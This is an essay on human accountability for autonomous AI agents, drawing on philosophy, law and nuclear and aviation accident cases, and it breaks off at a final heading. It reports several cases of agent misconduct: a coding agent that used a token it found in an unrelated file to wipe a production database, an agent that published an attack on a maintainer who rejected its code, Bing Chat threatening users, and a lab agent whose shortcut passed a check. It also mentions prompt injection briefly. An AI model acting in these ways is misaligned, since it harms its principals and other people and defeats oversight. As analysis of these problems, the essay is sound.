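# Whether People Can Stay Accountable for Highly Autonomous AI Agents

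## What it means to be accountable for an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. When an agent does harm, whoever it acts for, or an employee whose job was to watch it, usually has to answer for it. Agents now take too many actions, too quickly, for these people to review. Philosophers, accident investigators, psychologists and lawyers have all considered whether people in this position are still accountable in any real sense or only formally, often with older machines in mind.

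Suppose an employee in a retailer's accounts department asks an agent one evening to tidy the company's supplier records, and goes home. Overnight the agent makes 400 changes. It merges duplicates, corrects addresses and fills in missing tax numbers, nearly all of it correctly. But one change replaces a small supplier's bank details with an outdated account number from an old invoice, and the next payment run sends $30,000 to the wrong account. The company's list of agents names the employee as this agent's "owner", and the incident report names her as the person accountable.

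### The parties

There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes agents from older automation by what the user delegates, which is discretion as well as action. When the retailer's agent was given the goal "Tidy the records", it had to judge which of two bank accounts was the current one, and nobody at the retailer had told it how.

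An agent can use that discretion in ways that do serious damage. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts how Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car-rental platform PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine task in April 2026. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and wiped out the company's production database and backups.

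The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, which in the supplier case is the retailer. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. This is also the retailer, acting through its IT department when it sets permissions. The supervisor is the individual whose job is to watch or approve the agent's actions, which in this case is the employee who was asleep. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, though several companies often share that work. At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model inside it, and Railway the infrastructure that held the data. IMDA's diagram of the supply chain includes model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool suppliers, the deployer and end users.

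Crane was both the supervisor and the head of the deploying company, so the distinction between the two mattered little. In a larger firm, different people hold these roles, and the person with the title of owner may have the least power of anyone involved.

### Accountability as a relation

Calling someone accountable can be praise, much like calling them conscientious. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by Bovens, distinguishes this use from a more descriptive one, in which accountability is an institutional arrangement that lets somebody call the person to account. The second sense is the one that matters for agents, because even a conscientious employee can't explain a change she never saw.

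The detailed definition comes from Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which sought a way to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, court, auditor, parliament or journalist. The actor must explain and defend what they did to the forum, which can question and judge them. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a lost job or a ruined reputation.

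Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is merely supplying information. Other scholars had argued that reporting and debate were enough. On Bovens's view, transparency alone is not accountability, since a company could publish every record of an agent's run, to nobody in particular, without anyone having answered for anything. Accountability also differs from control, which directs conduct in advance through permissions and instructions. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect awkward questions later tend to adjust what they do beforehand.

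Accountability also differs from causing a harm, from moral responsibility and from liability. The agent's edit, the employee's request, the permission to edit bank details and the old invoice were all causes of the lost payment. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, which on most accounts requires that they knew enough and had enough control. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment, and it can exist without fault. For example, the retailer may well owe the supplier its money whoever made the mistake. A minister can be accountable to parliament for a civil servant's blunder without having caused it, deserving blame for it or owing damages.

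By this definition the employee seems to be accountable, since her manager can summon her, question her, find against her and discipline her. But the actor in Bovens's definition explains and justifies their own conduct, and all she did was type one sentence. She can justify that sentence but not the choice of one account number over another, because she did not make that choice and does not know how it came about. *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (Hron, 2026) describes the same mismatch for lawyers who use agents, where the system does more of the execution and the responsibility stays with the human. Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells such systems, so the criticism comes from within the industry.

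A forum also has to decide who the actor is. This can be hard because outsiders struggle to work out who in an organisation contributed what, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, go to whoever is at the top (the hierarchical approach), pick any member to stand for all, or judge each individual on their actual contribution. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate because it considers what people did instead of their formal position. An employee's name in an "owner" column records a formal position, so it doesn't meet that standard, even though it names an individual. If anything, it reverses the hierarchical approach, because the employee takes the blame for the people above them, whereas a minister takes it for the people below.

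### Four tests

So a relation of the kind Bovens describes can exist and still do very little. For a person who answers for an agent, real accountability seems to need four things:

1. Identity. Others can find out who answers for the agent.
2. Influence. That person had a real chance to affect the outcome, at the moment of action or earlier, through the agent's design and permissions.
3. Explanation. The person can say what happened, and can say it from reliable records.
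4. Consequence. Whatever follows, from a reprimand to a fine, reaches those who are able to prevent a repeat.

The employee passes on identity, and that is worth something. The supplier has someone to ring, and the inquiry has somewhere to start.

Her influence is harder to establish. She was not there when the agent acted, and being there would not have helped much, because checking 400 changes at one minute each takes six hours and forty minutes. But people can also influence an agent before it acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or others redesign the system or the task. In compliance oversight, someone enforces rules and contracts. The paper adds that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that something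 is wrong and has the causal power to change it. Someone who sleeps through the whole run may therefore have had plenty of influence if she decided beforehand what the agent could access.

Suppose that she did not. The IT department had given every agent in the finance team permission to edit the whole supplier table, and she could not narrow it. IMDA recommends that organisations require human approval for actions such as editing sensitive data or making payments. Requiring approval for changes to bank details would have given her a handful of edits to review and let the rest go through, though whether she would have spotted the bad one is a separate, empirical question. She did have some influence, since she could have declined to run the agent or not left it alone overnight. But a choice between using the tool as it comes and not using it is a weak basis for holding her accountable for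 each of 400 edits, and weaker still if her manager expected the job done by morning.

In the morning, the employee can explain little beyond the agent's own summary, which reports that it corrected 400 records. Passi and Singh regard such after-the-fact accounts as poor evidence because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A good-looking result is also a poor guide to how the agent reached it. In a computational biology laboratory that they observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the true mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the error only when they reviewed the procedure, which they had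 the records and expertise to do. The employee has neither the old invoice nor any record of why the agent relied on it.

The retailer harms itself most through the consequences it imposes. The employee gets a written warning, but the permission to edit bank details stays the same, so a colleague's agent can make the same mistake next month. As Bovens points out, accountability is supposed to work partly because people change their behavior when they expect a bad verdict. But this employee cannot change the permissions, so warning her does nothing to prevent another mistake, except perhaps by making her reluctant to use agents at all.

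Naming an owner does not have to go this way. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and that suitable oversight is in place. A risk team advises on access rights. The team that built the system chooses the model, configures the tools and handles updates, and the staff who use the drafts check them before anyone relies on them. Each group answers for roughly what it controls. This is an easy case, though, because a person reads the output before it has any effect, unlike with an agent that writes directly to a live database. We also can't tell from a chart of duties who would take the blame after a failure.

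*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) coined the term for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish drew the idea from accidents in nuclear power and aviation, and it closely fits the retailer's employee. The company need not have planned this, since Elish holds that the role can arise by accident as well as by intention. A moral crumple zone differs from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions for being responsible. In the supplier case, some people in the IT department plausibly do meet those conditions.

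### In what sense agents are highly autonomous

IMDA defines an agent's autonomy as the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal, so a highly autonomous agent need not have aims of its own. IMDA separates autonomy from action-space, the range of things that an agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy ranges from agents whose every action a human reviews and approves to agents that work without approval while a human observes, or audits the work afterwards. The retailer's agent was highly autonomous but had a fairly narrow action-space, limited to one set of records.

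One measure of an agent's autonomy is how long it works unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Only the longest stretches grew. The top one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. Those figures are now almost a year old, and agents have since become better at finishing long jobs alone. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates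 Vary by Task* (2026).

The total amount of work agents do probably matters more for accountability than the length of any one run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that its human staff work. This is an overstatement, because the underlying figure of 3.1 workdays measures running time, not output, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes clear. It comes to 24.8 hours of agent activity for every eight-hour human day. Watching all of that live would still take about three people doing nothing else. OpenAI is an extreme case, and few ordinary offices use agents this heavily yet.

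The 24.8 hours include subagents, which are agents that another agent has launched. A person instructs only the top agent, which then instructs the others, and mistakes can arise when one agent passes incomplete information to another. Passi and Singh give an example from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and directs four specialists. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. A supervisor who reads only the answer sees two city names, not how the agents arrived at them. The five agents exchanged 90 messages to produce that answer, and the log is 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

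## The argument that accountability becomes empty, and the replies

A company can name someone to answer for every agent it runs. Several philosophers have given reasons to think that this achieves very little when a machine acts quickly and unpredictably, because nobody involved can deserve the blame. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
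2. The supervisor of a fast, unpredictable agent neither knows about most of its individual acts nor controls them.
3. The agent's developer cannot foresee or control those acts either.
4. The agent itself is not the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame.
5. So when one of those acts does harm, people either blame someone unfairly or blame nobody.

The argument's conclusion is about blame, which is only part of accountability. But a forum that questions someone must eventually judge them. If the argument is sound, the forum can only judge them unjustly or not at all, and in that sense accountability would be empty.

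*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits these steps well. The leader of a research group has an agent manage her email. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines one meeting after another, each for a decent reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so a disproportionate number of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. The leader would never have chosen that. Suppose one of these students misses a deadline as a result. The leader did not know about the refusals, and could not have reviewed each one without doing the agent's job herself. The developer had never heard of her students. According to the argument, the student has nobody to blame.

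### How the argument developed

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were answering for less and less of what computers did. She adopted Joel Feinberg's view that someone is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and described four barriers to blaming that person. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

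One barrier is the problem of many hands, which in software extends to other firms' code and to hardware that can fail. Another is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. A third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last is ownership without liability, in which companies profit from software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service.

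Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that, according to its tests, will be right 94% of the time. Its developers can describe every misdiagnosis as an error they had predicted if the system performs as promised, and they can still call the shortfall a bug if it does worse.

With most of Nissenbaum's barriers, someone is still to blame, but that person is hard to find or easy to excuse. Cooper and colleagues trace these barriers to how firms produce software and institutions adopt it, so people could in principle remove them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines, no one is to blame.

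Matthias began with the ordinary rule that an operator who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule works because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. No manual can describe how a machine will behave if it goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had by then changed its own settings.

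He also did not think that supervision could help. Some machines have more information than the person supervising them. Others, such as the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, work too fast and handle too many variables for a person to follow. And if an expert could supervise every machine, the machines would not be needed.

Unlike the lift, a deployed agent has weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that stay fixed while it works, though it may store notes from one session to the next (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026, *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*). It can still behave unexpectedly because of misalignment, errors or prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the agent reads (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Krook concludes that an agent could commit a crime for which neither the user, the developer nor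 the AI is responsible. But a developer can test a system with fixed weights before releasing it, so the claim that developers cannot foresee harm is weaker for agents than for the lift. Developers can foresee kinds of mistake, such as an agent using a credential that nobody meant it to have, even if they cannot foresee which customer will lose a database.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), which imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error and its orders were clear. Whom should a court try for the war crime? The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what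 their grown-up children do. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, and armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But Sparrow argues that if the aircraft, unlike a shell, really does choose its target, the officer would be answering for a decision he did not control. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy.

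Sparrow considered having a person approve every decision to fire, but he did not expect that arrangement to last. Combat keeps getting faster, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and an army that keeps its operators will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Companies have a similar reason to let agents run without approval, since waiting for a person uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

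Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves. An army that uses such weapons therefore wrongs either the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or the officer, if he answers for what he could not control. Sparrow concluded that using them would be unethical. Matthias had reasoned in much the same way, but thought society could not manage without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and its laws. So someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide whether to stop using agents or to find another way of answering for them.

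### Control before the act

The first premise is ambiguous. If it means that a person must have control at the moment of the harm, it is false. A driver who sets out knowing the brakes are failing cannot stop at the next junction, but we still blame the driver for setting out. If control can come earlier, the premise is plausible, but it no longer follows that supervisors lack control. The research leader decided to hand over her email, and she could have told the agent never to turn down a student without asking her, or checked a list of its refusals every Friday.

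In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a theory of control that allows for this. People debating autonomous weapons had called for "meaningful human control" without explaining in detail what it was. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, merely requiring an operator in the chain is too loose, because operators often lack the information and time to decide well and tend to accept whatever the system offers.

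Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behavior would change if those reasons changed. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as depending more on how well a system's behavior fits its controllers' reasons and goals than on their direct causal influence.

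The research leader's agent fails on tracking because it responded well to immediate reasons, such as a full diary, but not at all to her commitment to her students. Baum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Giulio Mecacci's example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges well but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Meaningful human control is therefore a standard that an agent can fail, and if it does, the obvious question is why somebody deployed it anyway.

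Baum and colleagues describe how a principal might meet the standard with an agent that works too fast to watch. Before the agent starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what it is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must stop and ask. The research leader's agenda might tell the agent to keep unpublished manuscripts inside the group and to alert her if its refusals to students pass a certain number. Afterwards, the principal reads the records for patterns and revises the agenda. The research leader would see the repeated refusals to students and recognize a priority she had never thought to write down.

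Suppose, though, that the principal wrote a sensible agenda, read the records and kept revising, and the agent still exposed a colleague's manuscript in a way nobody could have expected. Baum and colleagues concede that she doesn't deserve blame, but they think she still owes the colleague an answer, which might be a justification, an excuse or an apology. They call this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it holds without fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that taking precautions is also a way of responding to those reasons, and that the principal had the opportunity to take them even if she could not foresee this particular leak.

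That seems right, and it fits Bovens's definition, which does not presuppose guilt. It also means the original argument is partly right, because nobody is to blame for some harms, even though somebody still has to explain them. It is harder to say what consequences a principal who did nothing wrong should face, beyond paying for the damage or changing the agenda.

Baum and colleagues also do not extend their account to agents that negotiate with each other, to several people who share oversight of one agent, or to principals that are institutions. The last exclusion covers the retailer and most other companies. They admit that agendas and review schedules can satisfy a regulator without changing anything. They accept, as many deployers would not, that if nobody can yet build a high-risk agent whose records a person can read and whose agenda she can revise in time, nobody should deploy one.

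### Employees and dogs

People have long answered for others they could not watch. A restaurant owner answers for a cook who poisons the customers, and a dog's owner answers for a bite, even if neither owner was in the room. The law often makes them pay even when they were not at fault, but there are also moral grounds for holding the restaurant owner accountable, since the owner chose the cook, gave the instructions and could have fired him.

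Agents differ from employees in ways that support the pessimists. As Baum and colleagues point out, a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. The subordinate also learns much from the people around him. An agent hasn't learned this way, and talking to it may not change how it will act. Unlike an agent, an employee such as a cook can also take blame himself, so customers aren't left with only the owner to blame, or nobody.

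Dogs are the closer comparison because, like AI agents, they can't take the blame. But a dog can do only a few harmful things, and an owner who knows that it might bite knows the main risk. The comparison therefore works best for agents that can take only a few kinds of action, where the principal can list in advance what might go wrong. It works much less well for an agent with access to a company's email, files and payments, because such an agent can cause harm in many more ways.

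### Whether a gap exists, and whether it would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible process that people can adapt to new technology, and that it includes more than finding a culprit. His argument is convincing about the duty to answer but less so about blame, because improving an agent's settings does little for a student who wants somebody to admit fault.

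Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks when responsibility gaps are supposed to arise and why they would matter. He rejects both the worry that they would have bad consequences and Sparrow's worry about the ethics of war. His view has some merit, since an agent that makes far fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaces may be worth having even if nobody is to blame for those that remain. Matthias himself noted that society already lives with blameless accidents. When a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is at fault and everyone shares the cost.

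The Mars vehicle is an easy case, however, because the loss fell on the people who sent it, but the unpaid supplier and the neglected student never agreed to depend on somebody's agent. Sparrow held that the families of the dead are owed an explanation of who decided and why, and a weaker version of that claim seems to hold for lesser harms. A company that treats a harm as nobody's fault is also less likely to look for the setting that allowed it.

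John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns decisions in which moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something wrong, as when a hospital has too few beds. Whoever decides has to live with that wrong. Danaher argues that delegating the choice to a machine could relieve people of this burden, but only if they accept that some responsibility is lost.

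Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor, takes nearly the opposite view in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Doctors call the feeling that remains after a justified but painful decision "moral residue", and Schiavi thinks that owning it is part of ethics. An agent can produce an expression of regret but cannot carry the residue. Whichever of them is right about hospitals, Danaher's argument applies to rather few of the things agents do, since mistakes like picking the wrong bank account for a supplier don't involve a tragic choice.

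### What earlier control leaves out

Accepting a risk does not make a person culpable for every result. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The victims would then have someone to hold responsible. But if two commanders sign for identical robots after taking identical care, and only one of the robots kills prisoners, it would be strange to call only that robot's commander a war criminal, because both commanders did the same thing. If they deserve blame, they deserve it equally, for taking the risk. Likewise, the research leader may be to blame for running an agent with no rule about students, but she would be no more to blame if it had turned away twenty students than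 if it had turned away two.

Earlier control is also often divided among several parties. The research leader wrote the instructions, but the university may have chosen the product, and different companies may have trained the model and built the email tool. Each had some influence over the refusals, and each can blame the others. Baum and colleagues reply that one party's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, so the principal and the provider can both owe a full answer. This reply works well for explanations but less well for blame, which usually depends on how much each person contributed, and it does not settle who has to fix the problem. Cooper and colleagues are fairly optimistic that people can trace a harm back through the chain, which they consider technically difficult but possible.

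The reply about earlier control is weakest for people who had no say in deployment. Suppose the university had installed the same agent for all its staff, with settings that the research leader could not change, and had told her that she was accountable for her own correspondence. She could not write the agent's agenda, and could do little more than complain if she happened to notice a problem. The retailer's employee was in much the same position. The reply does not justify blaming either of them, but it does justify questioning whoever chose the settings.

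Baum and colleagues concede that employers and funders may limit what a principal can put in the agenda, but they do not say how far this reduces what she must answer for. By their own reasoning, the reduction should be large, because they base her answerability on the opportunity to take precautions, and she had little. Schiavi deals with this difficulty more directly by proposing that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what it may do and can shut it down without penalty. That person would stay answerable even if the agent exceeded its permitted scope. An employee who inherits an agent along with its settings would not qualify, even if the company lists them as the human-of-record.

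Matthias seems to have moved in this direction too. In The Irish Times (2023) he said closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. That view is closer to Nissenbaum's complaint about owners who escape liability than to his own earlier claim that nobody has enough control to be responsible.

### The word "autonomous"

Some critics think that calling agents autonomous itself helps to shift the blame. Sparrow's distinction between two senses of the word shows how this could happen. A "fire and forget" missile is autonomous in that it works without immediate human control, and Sparrow thinks it raises no new ethical problem. Something is autonomous in a fuller sense if it acts on its own ends, and then, he argues, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Agents can be autonomous in IMDA's sense without having ends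 of their own, but a listener who hears that one "acted autonomously" may still excuse its owner.

Fortune (2026) called it convenient for AI companies when people describe agents as "going rogue", since human responsibility seems to disappear if the agents act by themselves. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, likewise see an incentive to persuade the public that models are "agentic". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use the verb "decide" only for people and institutions, and state who sets a system's purpose and thresholds. It acknowledges that "agent" began as a technical term for a system that selects actions to optimise some measure.

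Other writers find the vocabulary useful. Krook thinks "tool" is now the misleading word, because it suggests that any harm depends on the user, whereas an agent may go well beyond what its user asked for. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats autonomy as the amount of control a user cedes to a system, and finds that the risks to people rise as users cede more. In that usage, calling a system autonomous does not excuse anyone, since users had the control before they ceded it.

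There is less evidence that wording changes what companies do. Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft described the model as becoming "confused" in long conversations, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that describing the problem as shifting statistical outputs might have led engineers towards automatic filters and monitoring. But they concede that nobody can show this, and that the limits were defensible on technical grounds.

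Schiavi recounts an incident in which the wording at least provided an excuse. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Matplotlib code library, rejected a contribution from an agent, which then published a personal attack on him. The person responsible for the agent later told him anonymously that it had acted on its own, with little oversight. Someone could instead say that a person gave a program the means to publish and did little to monitor what it published, which would not make the agent sound like the culprit.

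## Operators blamed for automation failures in nuclear power and aviation

The person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could stay anonymous and blame the agent. The operators of a nuclear plant or an airliner can't easily do that, because people soon learn who was on duty. In Elish's view, blame in these cases tends to shift from the automation to the operators, who become what she calls "moral crumple zones".

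In a study first posted in 2016 and published in 2019, Elish compared what investigators and historians had established about two accidents with what newspapers and broadcasters reported. The accidents were the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Investigators described faults in design, training and management as well as operators' mistakes, but the headlines were mostly about the operators. Elish thinks early coverage influences how people later decide, formally or informally, who was responsible.

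### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water in a high-pressure circuit, and a second circuit of water carried the heat away. Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps in the second circuit stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island spent six months reconstructing what followed, and TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reprints the commission's timeline of the first day.

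Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. So far everything had gone as designed. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it jammed open, and cooling water began to drain out through it. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but not whether the valve had moved, and the operators assumed it was shut.

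Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. The accident would have been minor if the operators had left these pumps running. But the water level was rising in a tank called the pressurizer, and they took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They had also learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. So Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut down one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

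About a minute later the water in the reactor began to boil, but no instrument showed this directly. The steam pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further and seemed to confirm that Frederick had been right. The operators then drained off more water.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, another operator, told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The crew missed signs of the leak. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, for instance, and one procedure gave 200°F as evidence of an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew were used to high readings. Somebody closed a backup valve at 6:22, and nearly an hour passed before the operators turned the emergency pumps on again. Over a third of the core melted. The commission judged that the radiation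 released would have a negligible effect on physical health, and put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May an Associated Press story had a similar headline and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it hard to control. Elish also quotes the commission, which wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

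That quotation is rather misleading about the commission's view. The commission had just explained that by "people-related" problems it meant the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants, and in its next sentence it criticised the plant's management and the regulator as well as the operators. It agreed that the accident would have stayed small if the operators had kept the cooling on, but said that this did "not speak to the fundamental causes". An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had seen operators at another plant switch off their emergency cooling by mistake. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he wrote a memo urging the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

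Elish is also a little too generous to the operators on one point. She writes that nothing in the control room showed that valves on an emergency water supply were closed, but according to TMIA, two lights did. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The closed valves hardly affected the outcome, since Faust opened them after eight minutes.

Three Mile Island therefore supports Elish's claim about the press more than it would support one about official inquiries, although the commission noted that other investigators had attributed the accident to operator error. It also shows that operators can become a moral crumple zone even when everything said about them is true. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. He was right, but he did not explain why four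 trained men thought shutting them off was the safe thing to do.

### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 that Air France flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 31 May 2009 was a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, meaning that the pilot's stick sent signals to computers, which moved the control surfaces. In their usual mode, called Normal Law, the computers overrule any command that would make the aircraft stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. If the computers lose a reading they need, they switch to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots more direct control and removes the stall protection.

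The crash took less than four and a half minutes, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02, leaving two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into Alternate Law. The captain returned about a minute and a half later, after the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew.

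In between, according to Elish, one of the copilots pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice called out "STALL". Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The copilots had enough height and time to do this, but the one flying kept pulling back. When the second copilot tried to take over, one of them pushed forward while the other pulled back. Neither knew, because a pilot on an Airbus cannot feel how the other stick is moving.

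The stall warning then began to mislead them. The wings normally meet the air at an angle of about 3 degrees and stall at about 10. At 41 degrees, the computers rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. Near the end, one of the pilots said that they had tried everything and did not understand anything.

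BEA summed up the accident as a sequence of six events. The first was the loss of reliable airspeed readings, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do. BEA does not apportion blame, and its 41 safety recommendations also covered training, simulators, cockpit design and the supervision of airlines. But a hurried reporter could easily have read the list as blaming the crew. CNN's headline was that the pilots "failed to react swiftly". The story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

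French courts were still considering the crash long after Elish's study appeared. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but a higher court sent it to trial. In 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found them imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

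The court set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Airbus had classed the icing fault as "major" when a more serious classification would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft. It had also been slow to warn airlines, and had not introduced a stall recovery procedure or provided a cockpit display message explaining what had gone wrong. Air France had not trained its crews for the situation and had learned too little from similar icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court expressly rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

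All these faults came before the flight, when the companies still controlled the design, the warnings and the training. The pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the proceedings, wrote in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it had always objected to holding the pilots solely responsible for the crash.

The court may even have overcorrected. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with BEA's findings as an account of what caused the crash, but it makes more sense as a judgment about who deserved punishment. The consequences were also slight and late, with fines that Arab News called symbolic and a conviction almost 17 years after the crash. The conviction could still be overturned, since Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal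 to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases.

### The last part that can fail

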